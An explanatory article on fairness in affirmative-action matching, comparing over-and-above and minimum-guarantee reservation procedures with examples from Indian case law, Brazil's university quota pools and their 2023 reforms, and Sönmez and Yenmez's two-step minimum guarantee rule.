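# Fairness criteria for affirmative-action matching

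## How places are reserved and what a choice rule does

Affirmative-action matching allocates university seats, public posts and similar goods by ranking applicants by score while reserving some places for members of disadvantaged groups. India, whose constitution has allowed such reservations since 1950, runs one of the largest systems of this kind. Brazil has a quota law for its federal universities, and courts in the United States and the European Union have ruled on affirmative-action preferences there. Economists study the subject as part of matching theory, which deals with how to allocate things that aren't sold at a price. They state the conditions a fair procedure must satisfy and then prove which procedures, if any, satisfy them. Judges face the same questions when a rejected applicant points to someone with a lower score who was accepted.

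A *place* is one seat, post or position, and all places are identical. Every applicant wants one place and has a *merit score*, the number the authority would use to rank applicants if it reserved no places. The models assume that no two scores are equal. When real scores tie, India's Union Public Service Commission uses age and exam marks to break the tie, as Sönmez and Yenmez (2022) note in *Affirmative Action in India via Vertical, Horizontal, and Overlapping Reservations*. An *open place* is one that applicants from any group may compete for. A *reserved place* is one to which members of a particular group have the first or only claim.

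The *general category* consists of applicants who belong to no group with set-aside places. They have no special right to the open places, and members of listed castes compete for those places on the same terms. Aygün and Turhan (2026), in *Reconciling Affirmative Action and Merit in India*, found that Indian websites and even Supreme Court judgments blur this by writing "general category" when they mean open places. A member of a listed caste need not declare her caste, but if she doesn't, the authority treats her as general category and she can win only an open place.

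A *choice rule* is a procedure that determines who gets a place from any possible set of applicants. If A is the set of applicants and q is the number of places, the rule C selects a subset C(A) of A with at most q members. The rule must cover every possible set because an authority has to fix its procedure before it knows who will apply. Indian authorities publish the kind of place each winner holds as well as the winners' names, so Aygün and Turhan use what they call an assignment rule, which produces pairs of a person and a kind of place. Sönmez and Yenmez include the kind of place in the choice rule. Their broader definition is more convenient because the kind of place one person holds can affect who else gets in.

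### Fairness by score, and fairness within a group

When no places are reserved, fairness is easy to define. It requires that no place stays empty while an eligible applicant is rejected, and that no rejected applicant outscores a selected one. If there are four places and at least four applicants, only selecting the four highest scorers meets both requirements. The models do not cover whether the score measures the right thing.

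A reservation either changes nothing or gives a place to somebody outside the top four. In the second case, somebody in the top four loses her place to an applicant with a lower score. A reservation that has any effect therefore breaks fairness by score, and does so on purpose. Economists call a breach that the reservation does not justify *justified envy*, because the rejected applicant's envy is justified. It occurs when a rejected applicant outscores a selected one and was eligible for the place that person holds, and no reservation explains the difference.

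Reserving places for a group gives no reason to prefer a lower-scoring member of that group to a higher-scoring one, so this part of the old standard still applies in full. Indian law calls this requirement *inter se merit* (merit "among themselves"). A member of a group may not get a place if a higher-scoring member of the same group is refused one. The requirement is modest because it doesn't compare people across groups. An authority that gave every place to one group, in order of score, would fully satisfy it.

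### Open places first or reserved places first

An authority that announces "four places, two of them reserved for group A" still has to specify how it will choose, because it can fill the places in either of two orders.

The *over-and-above* procedure fills the open places first:

1. Give the open places to the highest scorers, whatever their group.
2. Give the reserved places to the highest-scoring members of the group who are still without a place.

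The *minimum guarantee* procedure fills the reserved places first:

1. Give the reserved places to the highest-scoring members of the group.
2. Give every place that remains to the highest scorers who are still without one.

In this example, six applicants, three from group A and three from group B, apply for four places, two of which are reserved for A. The merit ranking is a1, b1, b2, a2, b3, a3.

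| Applicant, best score first | No reservation | Over-and-above | Minimum guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | selected | open place | reserved place |
| b1 | selected | open place | open place |
| b2 | selected | rejected | open place |
| a2 | selected | reserved place | reserved place |
| b3 | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| a3 | rejected | reserved place | rejected |

The procedures differ over one place, which goes to a3 under over-and-above and to b2 under the minimum guarantee. Both procedures admit a1, but to different kinds of place. Under over-and-above, a1 takes an open place, which leaves both reserved places for a2 and a3. Under the minimum guarantee, a1 takes a reserved place, which leaves only one for a2, who would have been admitted on score anyway. The minimum guarantee selects the same people as score alone because it reserves two of the four places for group A, and two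 members of A already qualify by score.

The minimum guarantee changes the outcome when the group would otherwise fall short of it. If b3 and a2 swap ranks, the order becomes a1, b1, b2, b3, a2, a3, and A gets only one place by score alone. The minimum guarantee then admits a2 instead of b3 and changes nothing else. Over-and-above selects a1, b1, a2 and a3, so b2 also loses a place.

In the original ranking, b2 has no fair complaint under over-and-above. She outscores a2 and a3, but they hold reserved places, for which she was not eligible, and the two open places went to people who outscore her. Under the minimum guarantee, a3 has no complaint either, since everyone selected has a higher score. Both selections respect merit within each group and are free of justified envy, so an authority cannot choose between the procedures by comparing applicants pair by pair. It has to know whether the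 reservation is meant to guarantee the group a minimum number of places or to add places to those the group wins by score.

Economists were slow to separate the two. In *Minimalist Market Design*, Sönmez (2024) credits Hafalir, Yenmez and Yildirim (2013) with the first study of the minimum guarantee, *Effective affirmative action in school choice*. They were looking for something better than the usual cap on majority students, and they treated their procedure as the definition of a reserve, without discussing variants. Later work on the *processing order*, the sequence in which an authority fills open and reserved places, found that the order alone can change how many members of a group get in.

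### The two kinds of reservation in Indian law

India's Supreme Court had drawn the distinction two decades earlier. The case, *Indra Sawhney vs Union of India*, arose from a government decision to reserve 27% of central government posts for the Other Backward Classes, a large and varied set of socially disadvantaged communities. Writing for four of the nine judges, Justice Reddy (1992) observed that "all reservations are not of the same nature" and named two types, vertical and horizontal, "for the sake of convenience".

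*Vertical reservations* rest on Article 16(4) of the constitution, which lets the state reserve posts for any backward class it considers inadequately represented in its services. In 1992 these classes were the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes (officially listed communities with a long history of exclusion) and the Other Backward Classes. According to Reddy, the purpose was to let groups whom the upper castes had kept out of the administration share in state power. He also directed the government to exclude the socially advanced members of the Other Backward Classes, known as the creamy layer, from the reservation.

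A vertical reservation is a *set-aside*. Reddy wrote that if members of the Scheduled Castes win posts in open competition, "they will not be counted against the quota reserved for Scheduled Castes", which describes the over-and-above procedure.

*Horizontal reservations* rest on Article 16(1), the general guarantee of equal opportunity in public employment. Reddy's example was a reservation of 3% of vacancies for disabled people. Such a reservation cuts across the vertical ones. A disabled applicant from a Scheduled Caste takes a place reserved for Scheduled Castes, and a disabled applicant from the general category takes an open place, so the shares of the backward classes don't change. Reddy also held that vertical reservations should not normally exceed half of the posts, but he did not count horizontal reservations toward that limit.

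His opinion is less explicit about whether a disabled applicant who succeeds on score alone counts towards the 3%. A later Supreme Court judgment, *Rajesh Kumar Daria* (2007), settled the point for women, and Sönmez and Yenmez reproduce the passage in the *Supplement* to their 2022 article. Suppose 19 posts are reserved for the Scheduled Castes and at least four of them must go to women. The authority lists the 19 best Scheduled Caste applicants. If the list contains four or more women, it stays as it is. If it contains only two, the next two Scheduled Caste women replace the two names at the bottom. Women who succeed on score therefore count towards the four, which makes a horizontal reservation a *minimum guarantee*. The court corrects the merit list, whereas the economists fill the reserved places first, but both methods select the same people as long as the names removed are men's.

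The lists of beneficiaries have grown since 1992, and a constitutional amendment of 2019 added a vertical reservation for Economically Weaker Sections. *The Over-and-Above Implementation of Reserve Policy in India* (Aygün and Turhan, 2023) gives the current national shares as 15% for Scheduled Castes, 7.5% for Scheduled Tribes, 27% for Other Backward Classes and 10% for Economically Weaker Sections. That leaves 40.5% of places open. Horizontal reservations cover disabled people, women, former soldiers and some others. In lecture slides with the same title as their article, Sönmez and Yenmez (2023) put the usual share at 4 to 5% for disabled people and, in several states, 30 to 35% for women.

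*Indra Sawhney* explained the two kinds of reservation separately but gave no detailed procedure for applying them together, which later contributed to thousands of lawsuits.

### How much the principles settle

For set-asides alone, Sönmez and Yenmez derived three principles from the judgment: places go by merit within each group, people who win open places don't count against their group's quota, and no place stays empty while someone eligible for it has no place. They stated in words, without a formal proof, that only the over-and-above procedure satisfies all three.

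Aygün and Turhan objected that the wording was too loose, and they built small examples to show it. One has two places, one open and one reserved for a group, and three applicants. The best applicant is from the general category, and the other two belong to the group. Suppose the open place goes to the better of those two and the reserved place to the other. This respects merit within the group, respects the quota and fills both places, but the best applicant gets no place. The objection is correct if the wording is read literally, but it is narrow, because Sönmez and Yenmez plainly meant that open places go to the highest scorers. Aygün and Turhan acknowledge that this may have been the intended meaning.

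The principle can be repaired by requiring that if there are k open places, the k highest scorers receive them. With that change the result holds, and the proof is short. The repaired principle determines who gets the open places. If a member of a group still has no place, the group's reserved places must all be full, and merit within the group requires that they go to its highest-scoring remaining members. The authority therefore has no discretion over who is chosen. Aygün and Turhan restated the theorem in 2026 for rules that also specify the kind of place each person receives.

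### Testing a rule and testing a list

Aygün and Turhan defined the rule in that small case to agree with over-and-above for every set of applicants except the one they describe. An authority could use it for years and publish only correct results. Economists therefore test a choice rule against a definition for all possible sets of applicants, and the rule fails if it violates the definition for even one set. Six potential applicants form 64 possible sets, counting the empty one. For a thousand applicants, the number of sets has 302 digits, which is too many to check one at a time, so showing that a rule meets the definition requires a proof.

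The over-and-above rule never produces justified envy, whatever the pool of applicants. The open places go to the highest scorers, so everyone who holds one outscores any rejected applicant. If she belongs to a group with reserved places, those go to the group's highest-scoring remaining members, who also outscore her. She is not eligible for any other place.

The other test checks a single published result list for breaches of a fairness condition. Sönmez and Yenmez define each of their fairness conditions both for rules and for single outcomes, so either test can be used. A rejected applicant has the list, and she needs only to find someone who got in with a lower score and no stronger claim to protection. A court can check her complaint without any theory of the rule. Checking the list can also reveal mistakes in applying a sound rule, which can't be found by proving theorems about the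 rule.

A list with no visible defect reveals much less about the choice rule than a list with one. In the four-place example, the minimum guarantee and selection by score alone choose the same four people, so the list does not show whether the authority applied the reservation. Some defects never appear in a single list. For example, *incentive compatibility* requires that no applicant can gain by hiding a *privilege*, meaning a protected status she is entitled to claim, such as low income or membership of a listed group. To check this, one has to run the rule again on the same people with one declaration changed.

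## Comparing two applicants who hold several privileges: Brazil's university quotas

An applicant can hold several privileges at once. Since 2012, Brazil's federal universities have reserved places on the grounds of attending a public school, coming from a poor family and being black, and one applicant may meet all three criteria. If she loses a place to someone with a lower score, knowing that this person belongs to a protected group is not enough to tell whether the outcome is fair, because she may belong to one too.

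Aygün and Bó (2020), in *College Admission with Multidimensional Privileges*, proposed that an applicant's rejection is fair if everyone selected either scored higher than she did or claimed a privilege that she did not. Let θ(x) be the score of applicant x and T(x) the set of privileges she claims. A choice rule is unfair if it rejects x and selects y although θ(y) < θ(x) and T(y) is a proper subset of T(x), meaning that x claims everything y claims and something more. This makes precise the vaguest part of justified envy, the condition that no reservation explains the difference.

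Many pairs of applicants fall outside the test because neither set of privileges contains the other. For example, a poor white applicant and a better-off black applicant from the same public school can't complain about each other, whatever their scores. In their proofs, Aygün and Bó treat a selection as unfair only when the winner's privileges are a proper subset of the loser's. They once paraphrase their definition more strictly, requiring everyone admitted to have a higher grade or be "claiming strictly more privileges", which would let the poor white applicant complain about a lower-scoring black one. They can't intend this version, because it conflicts with their proofs and the rule they recommend would fail it. The proofs also leave out pairs with identical privileges, but this makes no difference because every reserve rule in the article ranks such applicants by score.

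The test is weak. Selecting by score alone passes it because every winner outscores every loser, but this ignores the reservation. Ranking applicants by number of privileges, with scores used only to break ties, also passes. Under that rule, a winner with a lower score than a loser must have more privileges, so the loser can't have all of the winner's privileges. But the rule can shut out everyone who has no privileges. Because the definition compares people in pairs, it sets no condition on how many of each kind get in. That needs a separate requirement, and Brazil's version of it caused the problems.

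### Five separate pools

Brazil's quota law, the Presidência da República's *Lei nº 12.711, de 29 de agosto de 2012* (2012), reserves at least half of the places in every federal degree programme for students who spent all of high school in public schools. The original law required half of those places to go to students from families with an income of at most one and a half minimum wages per person. It also required that self-declared Black, brown and indigenous students receive a share of the reserved places at least equal to their share of the state's population. Universities had four years to meet these requirements.

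The law gave only proportions. In October 2012 the Ministry of Education recommended a way to meet them, which divided each programme's places into five pools. Let q be the number of places and r the share of black, brown and indigenous people in the state. Two of the pools have qr/4 places each, two have q(1 − r)/4 each, all rounded up, and the remaining places are open. With 80 places and r at 25%, the pools look like this:

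| Privileges claimed | Places |
|---|---|
| Public school, low income and race | 5 |
| Public school and low income | 15 |
| Public school and race | 5 |
| Public school only | 15 |
| None (open places) | 40 |

Many applicants go through the Sisu, a central admissions system that uses scores from a national exam. *Sisu e Lei de Cotas* (Miranda, Torres and Golgher, 2024) explains that an applicant could enter only one pool for each course, and the highest scorers in each pool won its places. Anyone who claimed a privilege therefore competed only for quota places, even with a score high enough for an open one, as a government leaflet on gov.br confirms.

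Figueiredo (2024), in *Efeitos da concorrência concomitante e separada no acesso à educação superior pública*, points out that separate competition turned the quota into a ceiling. In a programme that reserved half its places, quota applicants could make up at most half of those admitted in the first round. Separate competition therefore differed from both the over-and-above procedure and a minimum guarantee, which also let members of the group win open places. The waiting list was less strict than the first round, because quota applicants on it received open places if their scores were high enough.

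### Gaining a place by dropping a privilege

Aygün and Bó's example has eight places and nine applicants, in a state where r is one half. Each of the four reserved pools then has one place, and four places are open. The applicants appear in order of score, with s1 the highest.

| Applicant | Privileges held | Result if all claim everything | Result if s6 hides her race |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, s2, s3, s4 | none | open places | open places |
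| s5 | school, income, race | school-income-race place | school-income-race place |
| s6 | school, income, race | rejected | school-income place |
| s7 | school, income | school-income place | rejected |
| s8 | school, race | school-race place | school-race place |
| s9 | school | school-only place | school-only place |

When s6 claims all three privileges, she is not admitted, because s5 beats her to the only place in their pool. Yet she outscores s7, s8 and s9, who are all admitted and each claim only some of her privileges, so all three cases violate the definition. She could get in by not disclosing her race, because she would then compete with s7 and win, or by not disclosing her income, because she would then beat s8. Claiming no privileges would not work, because s1 to s4 would take the open places ahead of her.

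She displaces s7, who now has the same complaint about s9. If s7 responds by hiding her own low income, she takes s9's place, and the eight highest scorers are admitted. The applicants can reach a fair result in this case, but only if two of them correctly guess what to leave off the form.

*Privilege monotonicity* is incentive compatibility for a single programme's choice rule. Whoever else applies, a rule that rejects an applicant when she claims every privilege she holds must also reject her when she claims fewer. Aygün and Bó use the term incentive compatibility only for systems in which applicants also rank several programmes. They assume that applicants can hide a privilege but can't invent one. This is realistic for income and schooling, where the university asks for documents, but less so for race.

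The lack of privilege monotonicity favours applicants who know more about how strong the competition in each pool will be. The Sisu helped all applicants a little by publishing provisional cut-off scores and letting them change their choices during registration, which lasted about a week.

### Two readings of the quotas

The five pools are based on a reading of the law that Aygün and Bó call *legalistic*. For each combination of privileges T, let q(T) be the number of places in its pool and n(T) the number of applicants who claim exactly T. A legalistic rule selects at least min(q(T), n(T)) of those applicants for every T. A poor black applicant does not count towards the places for poor applicants, because she also claims the privilege for black applicants.

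She does count under the reading that satisfies what they call the *spirit* of the quotas. For each combination T, the minimum is the sum of min(q, n) over T and every larger combination that contains T. The rule must select at least that many people who claim all the privileges in T, whether or not they claim others. Any rule that meets the legalistic requirement also meets this one, but the reverse does not hold.

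The two readings lead to different selections from the nine applicants. The legalistic reading requires the university to take s1 to s4, s7, s8 and s9, because nobody else has their combinations. That leaves one place for s5 and s6, and whichever is rejected has a higher score than s9 and claims more privileges. So for these applicants no legalistic selection is fair. The spirit of the quotas requires four public-school students, including at least two who claim low income, two who claim race and one who claims both. The eight highest scorers meet all of these requirements. They include three who claim low income, three who claim race and two who claim both.

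Proposition 2 in the article generalises the example using a condition called *weakly disadvantaged minorities*. The condition holds if, whenever a pool has more applicants than places, the first applicant below the cutoff scores lower than everyone who claims only some of the privileges she claims. If there are enough potential applicants to fill every pool, and at least one possible set of applicants breaks the condition, then no choice rule can be both legalistic and fair.

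The proof builds a set of applicants that leaves the rule no way out:

1. Since the condition fails, some applicant x is first below the line in her pool and outscores some y who claims only part of what x claims.
2. Take x and the applicants above the line in her pool. Add exactly enough applicants to fill each of the other pools, with y among them. There is now one applicant too many.
3. A legalistic rule must take everyone outside x's pool, including y. The person it rejects therefore comes from x's pool.
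4. Whoever that is scores at least as high as x, so she outscores y and claims more. The rejection is unfair.

If the condition holds, the old pools produce fair results, and when every pool has enough applicants, nobody can get in by hiding a privilege. The ministry's design therefore depended on people with more privileges scoring lower, at least near the cut-off. This was a reasonable assumption about averages, since low scores were a large part of the reason for having quotas.

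The problem doesn't arise with a single protected group whose members can also win open places. The minimum guarantee of Hafalir, Yenmez and Yildirim covers one group and keeps no places for people who lack the privilege, so a member of the group who fails to get in has lost every place to a higher scorer. The conflict arises when an authority keeps places for people with some privileges and excludes those who have the same privileges and more. Brazil did this in three of its reserved pools and with its open places, which in practice went to people who claimed no privileges.

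### The evidence from admissions

Aygün and Bó obtained the cut-off score (the lowest score that won a place) for every pool in 3,187 programmes in 2013, the first year of the quotas. The average cut-offs followed the ministry's assumption. They were 666 for open places, 652 for public school only, 639 for school and income, 635 for school and race, and 628 for all three.

Individual programmes often departed from this order, with at least one reversal in 1,730 of them. In 935 programmes, the cut-off for all three privileges was higher than the cut-off for school and race, so black students who claimed low income needed more points than black students who didn't. The cut-off for school and income was higher than the one for school only in 452 programmes, and the school-only cut-off was higher than the one for open places in 384.

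That is 54.3% of the total. The abstract has a different figure, "more than 49 percent", which Aygün and Bó (2021) kept when the article appeared in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics*. Bó repeated it in an interview for the American Economic Association, *Affirmative action's unintended consequences* (2021). The two figures are compatible, but "more than 49 percent" would be an odd way to report 54.3%, and the article does not explain the gap. The 54.3% figure is the better one to use because it follows from the counts.

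In 2013, economics at UNIFESP, a federal university in São Paulo, had a higher cut-off for places reserved for poor students from public schools (732.68) than for places reserved by school alone (719.46) or open places (719.26). A poor student from a public school with 725 points would have been rejected if she claimed both privileges but admitted if she claimed neither.

Aygün and Bó could not tell whether such a student existed, because they had the scores of the last people admitted but not of those rejected. A reversal shows where an unfair rejection could have happened. The argument that many did happen rests on how crowded the competition was, with 1,757,399 candidates for 129,319 places. The gaps were also large enough to matter, averaging between 9 and 15 points depending on the pair of pools, while nine-tenths of all programmes had cut-offs within a band of roughly 140 to 160 points.

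They expected the problem to shrink, though not to vanish, once the quotas were in full force. In 2013 a university could comply by reserving only 12.5% of its places, so many quota applicants competed for few places. Miranda and colleagues repeated the count for every year up to 2023 and found no such improvement. In the most common reversal, the cut-off for applicants with all three privileges is higher than the cut-off for school and race alone. It appears 920 times in their data for 2013, 2,031 times for 2020 and 1,637 times for 2023. These totals show that reversals persisted under full quotas, but not that a typical course became more prone to them, because the number of courses grew over the same period and universities added pools for disabled students in 2018.

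Miranda and colleagues also had records of individual applicants for 2018 to 2022, which the earlier study lacked. They found applicants who were rejected in one pool even though their scores were above the cut-off for a less restrictive pool in the same course. Not declaring race would have helped at least one applicant in more courses than any other switch. The calculation assumes that only one applicant switches at a time. If everyone in the same position had switched, the cut-offs would have risen and some of these applicants would still have been rejected.

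The University of Macau (2024), where Bó now teaches, puts such rejections at more than 10,000 in the first semester of 2019 alone. That is a small share of the roughly 1.2 million students who compete in the Sisu, but it is a lot of people to turn away from a programme meant for them. The quotas did change who got in, and *Affirmative Action in Centralized College Admission Systems* reports that the representation of non-white public-school students in the most selective federal degrees rose by 73% after the law.

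### The replacement rule

Under Aygün and Bó's remedy, everyone who claims at least the privileges attached to a reserved place competes for it, and the highest score wins. A poor black student from a public school can therefore win any reserved place, or one of the open places, which go by score alone. If nobody with the required privileges is left, the reserved place goes to applicants with other combinations, in an order that never puts someone ahead of a person who claims the same privileges and more.

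The rule is fair because it can't reject an applicant x and give a place to y, who has a lower score and claims only some of the privileges x claims. When that place is filled, x would still be available and would rank at least as high as y on privileges and higher on score, so the place would go to her. A similar argument shows that the rule satisfies privilege monotonicity, since claiming more privileges never lowers an applicant's rank for any place. The rule also satisfies the spirit of the quotas, and it meets the legalistic requirement whenever the condition about disadvantaged minorities holds.

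It selects s1 to s8 from the nine applicants and rejects s9, who had a protected place under the old system because nobody else claimed only the public-school privilege. A policymaker who wants fixed numbers of students with each exact combination of privileges has a reason to object. Aygün and Bó reply that affirmative action exists to help disadvantaged applicants, not to prescribe an exact mix, and that the old pools did not reliably deliver that mix either. For example, under those pools, when s6 hides her race, the university admits her as a poor applicant who is not black, brown or indigenous, and turns away s7, the only applicant who fits that description.

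In *Proposal to change the rules for the occupation of quotas* (2023), Bó and Adriano Senkevics tested the proposal by applying an alternative rule to the Sisu records for the first semester of 2019. The rule eliminated unfair rejections and the incentive to hide privileges. It hardly changed the shares of poor and of black, brown and indigenous students admitted, the average score, or the number of people who got their first choice. The reform would thus mostly have changed which of the quota applicants got in.

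### What changed in 2023

Senator Rogério Carvalho took up that work in a bill, *Projeto de Lei n° 2017, de 2023* (Carvalho, 2023). The bill would have forbidden any interpretation of the quota law under which a quota applicant could be rejected despite scoring high enough for an open place, or for a place in any other pool whose criteria she met. This would have put something close to Aygün and Bó's definition into law.

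Congress passed a narrower text, Law 14,723, which President Lula signed on 13 November 2023 (Correio Braziliense, *Cotas revistas e ampliadas*, 2023). It lowers the income limit to one minimum wage per person and extends the quotas to quilombolas, members of communities descended from people who resisted slavery. Under the law, applicants compete first for the open places, and those whose scores are too low then compete for the reserved ones. A decree published the same month on the presidency's website (Planalto, 2023) repeats this order for federal technical schools.

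That clause alone would not have helped s6, because the four open places go to s1 to s4 with or without it. If she then had to compete in only one reserved pool, she would still lose to s5, while s7, s8 and s9 got in. Filling the open places first protects quota applicants who score high enough for one of them, but it does not prevent unfairness between reserved pools.

The second half of the remedy came three days after the signing, in the Ministério da Educação's *Portaria nº 2.027, de 16 de novembro de 2023* (2023). This ordinance sets the following order:

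1. Open places, for which all applicants compete by score, whatever they have claimed.
2. Places for public-school students of any income. The first of these are for all such students, the next for disabled students, then for quilombolas, then for black, brown and indigenous students.
3. Places for public-school students with low income, in the same order.

An applicant who misses an open place then competes in every reserved pool she qualifies for, according to an announcement reprinted in O Mundo Diplomático (2024). This matters more than the order because the places for students "of any income" are also open to poor students, who lost access to them under the old system if they entered a different pool.

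With the nine applicants, s1 to s4 again take the open places. The place for any public-school student goes to s5, the one for black, brown and indigenous students to s6, and the one for low-income students to s7. The last place is for students who claim all three privileges, and none are left. Under the ordinance, an unfilled place goes first to black, brown, indigenous, quilombola or disabled applicants, so s8 gets it. Only s9 is not selected, and everyone selected scored higher than she did.

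The proof for the replacement rule also works here. An applicant who qualifies for a reserved pool still qualifies if she claims another privilege, and applicants within each pool are chosen by score. So if an applicant wins a seat over someone with a higher score, she must have claimed a privilege that the other did not. This is true for any order of the pools, so fairness is no reason to prefer the ministry's order.

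The order in which the university fills places still affects who gets in. Suppose two places remain, one for any public-school student and one for low-income public-school students. Three public-school students want them. In descending order of score, they are a, who has a low income, b, who does not, and c, who does. If the university fills the broader place first, as the ministry requires, a takes it and c gets the other. If it fills the narrower place first, a takes that one and b gets the broader place. Both results are fair. The ministry's order applies the over-and-above idea inside the reservation, so it tends to admit more people with several privileges.

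Figueiredo's simulations support the conclusion about fairness. He used application data from the Federal University of Viçosa to build 65 sets of applicants, each for one course and year. When quota applicants could compete for more than one kind of place, there were no unfair rejections in any set. He also found that filling the quota places first admitted more public-school students than filling the open places first. This result is harder to accept, because the order by itself has the opposite effect as long as all the reserved places fill. That is why over-and-above can admit more members of a group than the minimum guarantee. Some other difference between the simulated procedures probably explains the result.

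The ordinance is unclear about whether income counts when an unfilled place goes to black, brown, indigenous, quilombola or disabled applicants. If it doesn't, a better-off black applicant can take a place meant for low-income students ahead of a poor white applicant with a higher score. Aygün and Bó's definition permits this because each applicant claims a privilege the other does not, but the poor applicant may well consider it unfair. Universities asked the ministry how to reallocate these places, and it replied with a circular, *Orientações para comprovação documental do candidato quilombola*.

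Some universities also add a bonus to certain applicants' scores, which now counts only towards open places. The fairness proof assumes a single ranking throughout, but a bonus can give an open place to someone with a lower exam score. Whether that breaches the definition of fairness depends on whether the bonus is treated as part of the merit score or as another privilege.

A year later, the Ministério da Educação's *Portaria nº 1.127, de 22 de novembro de 2024* (2024) kept the order and extended the public-school places to students from community schools that serve rural populations. It put places that a university reserves under its own policies at the end of the sequence. It also requires applicants to state on the registration form that they want to compete for reserved places. An eligible applicant has no reason not to, because she competes for the open places either way. Socially vulnerable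 students also have a reason to opt in, because the 2023 law gives those who do so priority for student aid.

The University of Macau says Bó's approach became law in 2023, which is true of the open places. But applicants' right to compete in every reserved pool they qualify for depends on the sequence set out in the ministry's ordinances, which a later minister could amend without going to Congress. Carvalho's bill would have made that right harder to remove.

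Congress and the ministry corrected the problem for university applicants in Brazil, while Indian courts dealt with a similar failure involving set-asides and minimum guarantees. Aygün and Bó had warned that dissatisfied students could sue if selections departed from the legal rules. A related dispute concerned a national civil-service exam, where disabled applicants who scored high enough for open places were using up reserved ones. Federal prosecutors recommended a change, Brasil de Fato reported, and the ministry in charge adjusted the exam's algorithm so that the reserved places would go to other disabled applicants. The new interpretation relied partly on Law 14,723, although that law concerns admission to federal universities and technical schools.

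## Fairness when set-asides and minimum guarantees apply together

Indian authorities usually have to apply set-asides and minimum guarantees together. A woman from a Scheduled Caste is then eligible for both, and the two work in different ways. In their 2022 article, Sönmez and Yenmez stated four conditions that a fair choice rule should meet in this situation and proved that only one rule meets them all.

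A *trait* is a characteristic that carries a minimum guarantee, such as being a woman. The result is simplest when nobody has more than one trait. This is the case in many Indian recruitments, partly because disabled people are the only group with an explicit guarantee at the federal level.

### Counting guaranteed places

The guarantees usually apply separately to each kind of place. An announcement might promise women at least three of ten open places and at least one of four places set aside for Scheduled Castes. A woman who takes a Scheduled Caste place then does not count towards the three open places promised to women. The Supreme Court recommended this arrangement in *Anil Kumar Gupta v. State of U.P.* (1995), and most institutions follow it.

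To decide when a guarantee justifies choosing a lower score, Sönmez and Yenmez count how many guaranteed places a set of people can fill. Let v be a kind of place and g(v, t) the number of those places guaranteed to people with trait t. For any set X of applicants, the count is

n(v, X) = the sum, over all traits t, of min(number of people in X with trait t, g(v, t)).

Suppose the ten open places carry a guarantee of three for women and one for disabled people. If the ten people selected include five women and nobody with a disability, the count is 3 + 0 = 3. Selecting a sixth woman would leave the count at 3, but selecting a disabled man would raise it to 4.

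Selecting an applicant over a higher-scoring one is justified if swapping them would reduce the number of guaranteed places filled. If three places are guaranteed to women and five of the ten selected applicants are women, replacing the lowest-scoring woman with a higher-scoring rejected man still leaves all three guaranteed places filled, so the guarantee doesn't justify selecting her ahead of him. If only three of the ten were women, the same swap would leave only two of those places filled, and he would have no valid complaint.

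### The four conditions

Let S(v) be the set of applicants who get places of kind v, and q(v) the number of places of that kind. The letter o stands for open places and c for places set aside for group c. As before, θ(i) is the merit score of applicant i. A plus sign means adding a person to a set, and a minus sign means removing one. Each condition must hold for every possible set of applicants.

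1. *Non-wastefulness.* A place may stay empty only if no rejected applicant is eligible for it. If S(v) has fewer than q(v) members and j has no place, then j is not eligible for v.
2. *Maximal accommodation of minimum guarantees.* No rejected applicant could help to fill a guarantee that is still short. For every rejected j who is eligible for v, n(v, S(v) + j) = n(v, S(v)).
3. *No justified envy.* An applicant may get a place ahead of an eligible, rejected applicant with a higher score only if a guarantee needs her. If i is in S(v), j is rejected and eligible for v, and θ(j) > θ(i), then n(v, S(v) − i + j) < n(v, S(v)).
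4. *Compliance with set-asides.* A member i of group c may use one of the group's set-aside places only if she has no claim to an open place. This has three clauses:
   - Every open place is full.
   - If someone with an open place has a lower score than i, a guarantee needs that person. For every j in S(o) with θ(j) < θ(i), n(o, S(o) − j + i) < n(o, S(o)).
   - Adding i to the open places would not fill another guaranteed place, so n(o, S(o) + i) = n(o, S(o)).

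The envy condition is stricter than Aygün and Bó's definition for Brazil, which allows a university to rank applicants by how many privileges they have. Under the envy condition, once the minimum guarantee for women is filled, a woman has no priority over a man with a higher score.

The first three conditions protect people who have no place, while compliance with set-asides concerns those who have one. It matters because a member who uses a set-aside place she doesn't need takes it from the next person in her group.

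### The 1995 rule and the two-step rule

*Anil Kumar Gupta* also laid down a procedure for applying both kinds of reservation, which Indian authorities had to follow for 25 years. It starts from a list based on set-asides alone and then corrects it. With women as the only people who have a guarantee, it works like this:

1. Draw up a provisional list with the over-and-above procedure.
2. If the open places include too few women, remove the lowest-scoring men and bring in the next women from the general category.
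3. Correct each group's set-aside places in the same way, using women from that group. Members who lost a provisional open place in the previous step compete here too.

The problem comes from the words "from the general category". Under the judgment, the authority should accommodate such candidates "against their respective social reservation categories", and courts took this to mean that a Scheduled Caste woman could count toward the women's guarantee only within the Scheduled Caste places. She could still win an open place if her score put her among the top q(o) applicants. According to the supplement by Sönmez and Yenmez, the courts' main stated reason for the restriction was to avoid reserving too many places for members of the protected classes.

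A shorter version of the rule makes the repair easy to see. It first fills the open places by running the minimum guarantee procedure on the general category together with any protected applicants among the top q(o) scorers. It then fills each group's set-aside places by running the procedure again on the group's remaining members. Sönmez and Yenmez proved that this version selects the same people as the Court's when nobody has more than one trait.

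Their alternative, the *two-step minimum guarantee rule*, changes only the pool for the open places:

1. Fill the open places by running the minimum guarantee procedure on all applicants.
2. Fill each group's set-aside places by running it on the members of the group who still have no place.

The High Court of Gujarat set out the same rule in August 2020, in a case about women's places. Its example has 51 open places, 17 of them for women. If the top 51 applicants include only ten women, the authority removes the seven lowest-ranked men and adds the next seven women on the merit list, whatever their group. It then fills the 12 Scheduled Caste places, for which any Scheduled Caste men it removed are eligible.

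### Five applicants for three places

Sönmez and Yenmez compare the rules on an example with two open places, one of which must go to a woman, and one place set aside for group c, which can go to a man or a woman. In the labels below, the first letter gives the applicant's category, general (g) or group c, and the second shows whether the applicant is a man or a woman.

| Applicant, best score first | 1995 rule | 1995 rule if cw hides her group | Two-step rule |
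|---|---|---|---|
| gm1 | open place | open place | open place |
| gm2 | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| cm | set-aside place | set-aside place | set-aside place |
| cw | rejected | open place for a woman | open place for a woman |
| gw | open place for a woman | rejected | rejected |

Under the 1995 rule, the provisional list gives the open places to gm1 and gm2 and the set-aside place to cm. At least one open place must go to a woman, so gm2 loses his place. Only general-category women are eligible to replace him, so the place goes to gw, who has the lowest score of all. Under the two-step rule, both women are eligible, and the place goes to cw, who has the higher score.

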